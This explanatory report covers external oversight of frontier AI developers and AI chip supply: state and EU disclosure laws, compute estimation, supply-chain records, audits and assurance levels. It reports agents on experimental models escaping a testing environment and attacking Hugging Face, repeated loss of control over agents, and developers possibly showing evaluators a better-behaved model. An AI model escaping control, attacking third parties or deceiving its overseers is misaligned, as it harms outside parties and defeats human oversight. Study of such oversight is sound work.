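# External oversight of AI development and chip supply: disclosure, audits and shared verification

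## What is overseen, and who could oversee it

External oversight of AI means people outside the industry checking how companies build and use the most capable AI models, and where the chips behind those models end up. Companies that train models at or near the most capable level are called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All of them depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes from specialised chips that very few firms know how to make. The two subjects belong together because a developer can be vague about its model, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, and the other companies that made, shipped and housed those chips kept records.

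Several kinds of outsider could do the checking:

- State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, can sue companies that break state law, including the disclosure laws for frontier developers that California and New York have passed.
- The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. It can request information and test models, and since August 2026 the Commission can also impose fines.
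- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models, sometimes before release, with the developer's cooperation.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls on advanced chips and investigates breaches.
- Non-profit evaluators such as METR test models and review developers' risk reports, on terms they negotiate with each developer.

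### From training run to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together predict what comes next in a piece of text. In pretraining, the developer feeds in trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The developer holds almost all the important information about this stage, including which data it used, how many tokens, and how long the run lasted. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company also knows how many it supplied and for how many hours. The AI Office has the clearest right to ask for this information. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) encourage developers to talk to the Office informally during training.

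Later training turns this predictor of text into a usable product. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then has it attempt tasks repeatedly and rewards the better attempts (reinforcement learning). The developer holds the reward criteria and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An auditor would want both because they show how an ability or an unwanted behavior developed, but few outsiders get such material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators could only send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can.

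Before releasing a model, sometimes long before, developers use it inside the company to write code, run experiments and generate training data for its successors. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described this internal use as wholly ungoverned. California has since required developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from it, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law doesn't specify which facts the summaries must include. The paper lists facts worth disclosing, most of which only insiders know, such as how much of the company's internal computing goes to the models that do its most sensitive work, whether those models run for seconds or days without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert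 reviews. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) draws a comparison with drug regulation, which requires a pharmaceutical company to send its trial protocols to the US regulator before and during testing, well before a drug reaches pharmacies.

Once a model is released, anyone with an account can test it, and an attorney general can act on complaints. But the public sees only the version on sale, with its safeguards on, and developers often change that version without letting evaluators examine it again.

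### Estimating the compute behind a model

Training compute is one of the few facts about a model that an outsider can estimate in two independent ways, which is partly why lawmakers use it to decide which developers their rules cover. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. For most language models a short formula comes close:

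training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the factor of 6 by counting the operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The error then passes back through the network, which takes two more calculations of the same size at each layer, one to work out how that layer's parameters should change and one to pass the error to the layer before. These add 4 FLOP, for a total of 6.

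Training a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹³) takes an estimated 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is twelve times the threshold for the EU's stricter tier.

The second route calculates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At half that speed, 50,000 of them would need about 56 days to reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer reported that figure but its data centre's logs showed the same 50,000 chips busy for four months, somebody should ask what the chips were doing for the other two months. There may well be an innocent explanation, since the same chips also run experiments and serve customers.

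Neither method is exact. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for these only the active parameters count. If our trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, the estimate would fall to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The hardware method depends heavily on utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. When the developer of the models in *Thomson* (2026) applied the Commission's methods to its own work, measured utilisation gave a compute estimate about 2.2 times as high as a flat assumption of 30 per cent would have. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent.

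Reinforcement learning also complicates the count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute used to generate each attempt, score it with a reference copy of the model, and train on it. By the arithmetic above, these steps take roughly 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOP per parameter per token. An estimate based only on pretraining tokens leaves out this compute.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10 must include the compute for all 100 in the model's total. It does not have to count safety tests or failed experiments. It also does not have to count the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to teach a smaller one (distillation). This seems the most consequential exclusion, because a small model can gain a good deal of skill from a parent whose training compute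 is left out of its total.

### From chip design to cloud customer

An AI chip passes through many more companies than a model does. Nvidia, the dominant designer, owns no chip factories. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung as its foundries, which print circuits onto silicon wafers. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the product. Server makers build these products into complete machines. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker, while others go through distributors, who mostly sell to resellers. Finally, a data centre operator installs the machines and may rent their computing power to cloud customers who never own a chip.

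A few firms dominate the early steps of the chip supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts one firm's share of AI chips at about 86 per cent and TSMC's share of advanced packaging at 90 per cent, while three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory. These market-research estimates change from quarter to quarter, but no plausible revision would show that these steps are not concentrated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabrication plants that matter for AI chips at fewer than 20, so overseers can count the chips most easily at production.

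Counting chips as they leave the factory does not show where they go, and they become harder to trace further along the supply chain. Server assembly uses thousands of components and sites in Asia, the United States and countries such as Mexico, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes it as much harder to trace than the steps before it. Resale is harder still to trace. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a handful of large distributors supplying numerous small resellers around the world. Public sources are no substitute for the companies' own records. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) tried to reconstruct the chain from public sources and describes its own map as incomplete.

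| Step | Who holds the records | What the records can show | Outsider who could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and its few rivals | Chips ordered, first buyer | BIS |
| Foundry, memory, packaging | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | Chips made for each designer | The government where the plant stands; inspectors under a future treaty |
| Server maker | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo and others | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it | BIS |
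| Distributor and reseller | A few large firms, then many small ones | The next buyer | BIS, with foreign governments' help abroad |
| Data centre | The operator | Serial numbers of the chips on site | BIS, or an auditor if the export licence provides for one |
| Cloud customer | The cloud company | Who rents how much computing power | An auditor, if the cloud company agrees |

Responsibility also weakens along the same route. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells their chips, unless they knew that the buyer meant to divert them to a forbidden place or use. If a sale shows warning signs, they have a duty to inquire, so they can't escape liability by refusing to look. A foreign reseller remains bound by US export law, but checking its books may require its government's cooperation. The paperwork that BIS holds shows cumulative shipments,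 but not which chips are in a given building today. As for the last row, US export rules did not regulate cloud access as of September 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

### Disclosure, evaluation, audit and inspection

People use these four words loosely, and a company that has done one of these things may be happy to get credit for another.

Disclosure is information a company gives to the public or a regulator about itself. For example, Anthropic stated that its staff had widely used its Mythos model internally during the later stages of development, and nobody outside the company had to confirm this.

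An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. AISI and CAISI ran evaluations before several releases and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But even a good evaluation may not show, for example, that employees use a version with fewer safeguards, or that the company lets a model change its own training code without review.

An audit is a wider, independent check of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public evidence. An early example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model might undermine the company's own work). Anthropic shared internal documents and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, based on how much confidence an audit can justify, and place METR's review among the first audits at the lowest level. They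 also hold that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist.

In a physical inspection, an inspector goes to a data centre, reads the serial numbers on a sample of chips and compares them with the export records. This method isn't foolproof. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, alleging a scheme in which dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines already smuggled to China. One of the accused allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald sensibly conclude that inspectors should check credentials and make sure the equipment works.

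### The company's own word, and the risk of capture

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, but its own report may be unreliable because it also wants to ship the product. Managers can press a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. Even an honest team can share its colleagues' blind spots. Readers outside the company cannot tell whether the company ran ten tests and published only the six that went well.

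Deliberate deception may be rarer, but it has precedents. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. A developer could in principle similarly give evaluators a better-behaved model than the one it uses.

Self-reporting is still useful. A published claim records what the company said and when, and Charnock and colleagues value it because others can check later claims and conduct against it.

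Bringing in an outsider helps only for as long as the outsider stays one. Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. It needs no bribe. An evaluator that must ask a developer's permission to see the next model has a reason to word this year's findings gently, and Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators do depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, while developers have a large say in the timing, scope and publication of the work. Financial auditing shows where that can lead. In their account, the failures at Enron and Wirecard illustrate what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. (Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out or promote AI audits, so their preference for private auditors under public supervision deserves a small discount. On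 this point, though, they are arguing against their own convenience.)

Government bodies, by contrast, struggle to hire and keep people who understand the technology, and an agency short of expertise will tend to borrow it from the companies it regulates. Market concentration probably makes all these problems worse. An accountant who offends one client can find others, but an AI evaluator has only a handful of frontier developers to work with, and BIS polices a market where one company sells most of the chips.

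## Requiring developers to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. These laws mostly require a company to state its own rules and follow them, and none specifies how dangerous a model may be.

California settled on this design after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Newsom warned that it could give the public a false sense of security, and he asked a group of researchers for advice. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires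 no particular test. In an analysis, the California State Assembly called it a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of California's definitions word for word. In the EU, companies that sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way.

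| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ FLOP for the stricter tier |
| Revenue test for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
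| For the public | Safety framework; report with each new model | Safety framework; report with each new model | Safety framework; report with each new model | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| For the regulator only | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Full framework and model report; incident reports; technical documentation on request |
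| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Employees who report | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | Nothing in the Act | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | EU whistleblower directive; Code commitment not to retaliate |
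| Outside assessment | Developer describes its own approach | Developer describes its own approach | Annual audit from 2028 | External evaluators under the Code, with two exceptions |

### Who has to disclose

All three states first use training compute to decide which developers are covered. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted California text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run intended to exceed that threshold. If it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must meet the full set of duties.

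A smaller frontier developer has far fewer obligations. With each new model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the clause on civil penalties for these failures mentions only large frontier developers, so an attorney general would probably need another law to punish a smaller one. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but almost no sales would count as a smaller developer.

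The EU has no revenue test, and its compute threshold is ten times lower. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would fall under all four regimes. The version that used a tenth of its parameters at a time, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall only under the EU's stricter tier.

None of the states makes a developer publish its training compute, which determines whether the law applies, so outsiders currently have to estimate it. In the EU, developers must record it in technical documentation that the AI Office can request. California's Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendations on updating the definitions by 1 January 2027, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

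### What the public sees

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

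The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the developer uses, the security of unreleased model weights (the model's parameters) and the risks of internal use. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, and this difference in wording might matter in court. In both states, the developer still chooses the thresholds and the safeguards.

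The framework has legal force because a large developer must comply with it as well as publish it. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy mostly risked embarrassment, but now the California attorney general can sue. But this also gives a company's lawyers a new reason to write the policy loosely, because violations of a vague commitment are hard to prove.

A company can also change the policy. Under all three laws, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Going by the texts alone, it could relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Developers were already revising policies close to releases before these laws applied. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released its o3 and o4-mini models. In May 2025 Anthropic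 narrowed the range of insider threats that one of its security standards had to withstand, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Both changes may have been sensible, but outsiders had very little time to object before the releases.

The other public document is a transparency report, which the developer must publish by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that developers already publish with most models, can serve as the report. The duty begins with release to third parties, so a model used only inside the company needs no public report, even if employees have used it for months.

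Illinois also requires these summaries to be machine-readable. The reports must summarise assessments made under the company's framework, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't require a framework until 2028. Most of its other provisions start in January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's law should fill this gap in practice, since it already requires the same companies to have a framework.

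### What only the regulator sees

New York and Illinois have copied California's requirement that large developers send the state quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers have to summarise "any assessment" they make of this risk, but the laws set few requirements for how often or how thoroughly to assess it. In California a developer can also specify a different "reasonable schedule" for the summaries, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to it. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's emergency management agency. The public cannot obtain the summaries or incident reports through public-records requests. New York's office can also consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, which may prove valuable because it would not have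 to wait for the legislature to pass another act.

The EU Code requires companies to tell the public less and the regulator much more. By the time a signatory releases a model in the stricter tier, it must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must describe the model, explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and document its evaluations. It must also include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can judge the results themselves. The company may redact the Office's copy only where national security law requires it. In a letter about California's plans, OpenAI (2025) argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many the state was considering. That is fair about the subjects covered, but people in California can't read a confidential report to the AI Office.

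The Code requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, in addition to the company's own testers. A signatory can skip this if it shows that the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. There are few such evaluators, and the company runs the search itself, so the exemption for failed searches could cover many models.

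### Redaction

In all three states, a developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. No official has to approve the redactions, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

Some redactions will be necessary. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, or of how to get past a company's security, would be dangerous to publish. Trade secrecy is the justification most open to abuse, since nearly any detail of how a company tests its models has some commercial value. Companies are willing to interpret it broadly. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) covers xAI's challenge to a separate California law on training data,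 which the company called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Readers of a redacted framework cannot tell whether a deletion was justified. The attorney general can demand the original in an investigation, but first needs a reason to open one.

### Reporting incidents

The state laws recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
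- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This is a good rule because it prevents a company from delaying its report until an internal investigation has settled every detail. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

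The EU Code's deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, for example to health or property.

California's legislators had apparently not planned for what happened in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly, but nothing in SB 53 had required it to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*,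 which draws on reporting by Politico.

The definitions explain why, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category was deception of the developer, for which the state would have had to show both that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU Code's five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks and fits the event much better, although it is less clear how far the duty covers unreleased models.

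In August OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) suspected that the change might also hold back competitors. That may be so, but the law did have a gap. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the attorney general's complaint alleges OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These aren't 80 confirmed attacks, but few of them would probably have met the law's definition of an incident.

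A shorter deadline would not have helped with Hugging Face either, because these deadlines all run from when the developer learns of an incident, and OpenAI was slow to notice this one.

### Employees who report

Employees may notice what a company's monitoring or published reports leave out. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a danger, or to use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The law's protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

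Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The person who files a report gets a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except that no one sees a report that accuses them.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This demanding standard helps the employee a good deal, because the company usually holds the records of why it dismissed someone. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would scare other employees out of speaking up.

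The protection covers only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team who comes across a falsified test result may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The definition of catastrophic risk limits the protection further. After an event like the Hugging Face attack, an employee would probably be safer reporting that the company had breached its own framework than arguing that lives were at risk. A vaguer framework therefore also leaves employees with less to report.

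Illinois's provisions closely follow California's and add the emergency management agency to the list of recipients. But the Illinois act creates no private right to sue, so an employee would need to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. New York's RAISE Act has no section on employees. Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has adopted protections modeled on California's, with the ban on retaliation in force since October 2026. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and signatories of the Code commit to tell staff every year how to report.

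### What companies disclose by choice

The best measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator covers whether a company has disclosed a particular fact about the resources behind its main model, the model itself, or its use after release. The team asked companies to submit their own reports, gathered the information itself for six that had not, and consulted companies to clarify their practices.

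The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The big developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little reason to aim for a high one. Disclosure was weakest on training data, training compute, and how people use the models and with what effect. Most companies published evaluation results, but often in too little detail for others to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

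The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes in method. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. The team also added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, none of which scored well. The small declines at Amazon (2 points), Anthropic (5) and Google (6) could easily reflect the new criteria. The larger declines at OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37) are harder to explain that way. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

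The scores date from before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law works. They suggest which facts companies will withhold unless required to disclose them, and the state laws don't require disclosure of most of those facts. Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, but companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

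### When a company appears to break its own framework

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had placed in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at this level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

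OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the same documents, did not find them ambiguous. Clarifying a framework when a model is released has much the same effect as amending it at the last minute, but the company doesn't have to call the change an amendment.

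Even on OpenAI's reading, the case depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding seems to have followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

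California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents, but its two claims rest on the state's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that the company's safety statements were deceptive, and OpenAI's answer that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office also complained that OpenAI had left detailed questions unanswered. Days before the state sued, four non-profits had filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.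 Neither case had produced a ruling by early December.

### Disclosure without an audit

Supporters of requiring disclosure without audits have a reasonable case. Disclosure adds little expense, because the leading developers were already writing safety frameworks and system cards before any law required them. Companies can revise their tests as the science improves, without waiting for legislators to amend a statute that specifies an outdated benchmark. There is also no auditor for the industry to capture. A weak audit could do harm if a clean report from a friendly firm led the public and the attorney general to stop asking questions. Newsom's objection that SB 1047 could create a false sense of security applies here too. Disclosure also lets critics scrutinize developers at no cost to the state. The Midas Project could bring its complaint only because OpenAI had published both the framework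 and the safety report.

But the Codex dispute also shows the limits of that approach. Outsiders could compare two documents and find an apparent contradiction, but they could not examine the proxy tests, see how the model performed on long tasks, or read what OpenAI's internal advisory group had been told. Some of that material would help attackers or competitors if published, so someone with technical skill and confidential access would have to examine it on the public's behalf.

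Confidential filing solves only part of this. The states send their most sensitive reports to emergency-management and financial regulators, which have little obvious reason to employ people who can judge the quality of an autonomy test. The EU's AI Office was set up for this work and receives far more evidence, but it still depends largely on what the company chose to test. Illinois will instead require an annual audit from 2028, and auditors will have access to unredacted documents.

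The argument against relying on disclosure alone seems stronger, at least for the largest developers. An audit costs little relative to their revenue, and the risk of capture is mainly a reason to be careful about who does the auditing and who pays for it. It is less clear that a small developer with one model just over the threshold should face the same audit requirement. For that company, an honest public framework and protections for employees may be a sensible place to start.

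## Setting the scope, depth and access of an audit

Before an audit starts, the auditor and the developer have to agree on what the auditor will examine, how certain the conclusions need to be, and which confidential information the auditor may see. Illinois will require annual audits, but this requirement settles only some of these terms, since an auditor could check a developer's compliance by reading documents for two weeks or by observing the company for a year.

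### A model, a system or a company

The narrowest audit covers a single model. A broader one covers a deployed system, which also includes the model's instructions, filters, tools and monitoring. The broadest covers the developer as an organization, including all its models, its chips and the people who decide what to release. A narrower audit costs less and gives a clearer answer, and it may be enough for a hospital that wants to buy one product.

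Brundage and colleagues nevertheless argue that auditors should treat the whole company as the main object. They worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which readers take an auditor's correct finding about one part for a finding about the whole. A developer has many models, and the flagship product may behave better than the others. A new tool or a looser filter can change a system's behavior the day after the audit ends. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still help with it piece by piece when an agent program splits the work into many steps. A company can also guard its public product well but its stored model weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

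To avoid these errors, the lead auditor would look at models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware matters because unexplained chip use can be a sign of training runs the auditor doesn't know about, or of a company that doesn't understand its own activities.

The argument is convincing, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors do not yet have a standard method for combining findings about models, chips and committees into one judgment of a company. Until they do, an audit of a single system is still useful if the auditor states plainly what it left out.

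Whatever the object, the auditor also has to choose which risks to look for. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or help with weapons;
- unintended behavior, from deleting critical files to escaping human control;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or user data;
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

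They compared this list with the 300 most recent AI incidents in a public database. The list covered all of them except those that did little harm or didn't involve frontier AI. It leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI. They judge that the California and New York laws cover information security fully, the first two categories partly and the last not at all. An auditor who checked only compliance with those laws could therefore give a clean report to a company whose chatbot encourages self-harm.

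### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At higher levels, the auditor checks more and takes less on the company's word. A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Evidence used | What the auditor takes on trust | Duration | What it can rule out |
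|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents; a few interviews | Most of what the company states | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training logs; compute records; interviews across departments; repeats of some company tests | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Months at least | Careless practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures |
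| AAL-3, high | All models, inside and out; any document, decision or employee; continuous monitoring; an account of all major computing | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; chips that prove their own state cryptographically; several independent teams; short-notice inspections | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

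They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI now, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company might be, for example, one that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year.

They called the top two levels not yet feasible, mainly because the auditor would have to show that nothing important is missing. Small acts can matter a great deal, such as an employee switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The evidence the auditor needs is often what the company most wants to keep secret, and the techniques for checking it without revealing it don't yet work at the scale of a frontier model. Systems also change so quickly that the auditor would need continuous monitoring.

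One guess is that, with serious investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Outside access, which is part of what these levels need, has since come closer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive has promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the internal risk staff. Such a team could see a great deal, but to show that it had seen everything, it would also need an account of the company's computing.

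### One claim, checked four ways

Suppose a developer states that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before anyone in the company uses it. The auditor first has to make the claim precise. For example, it is unclear whether the company has "used" a half-trained checkpoint that grades another model's answers. The auditor and developer might agree on a narrower claim, that no checkpoint receives real work or access to company code until the safety team has signed a report on its biological, chemical and cyber abilities. The auditor could then decide what to ask for based on the evidence that Brundage and colleagues list for each level.

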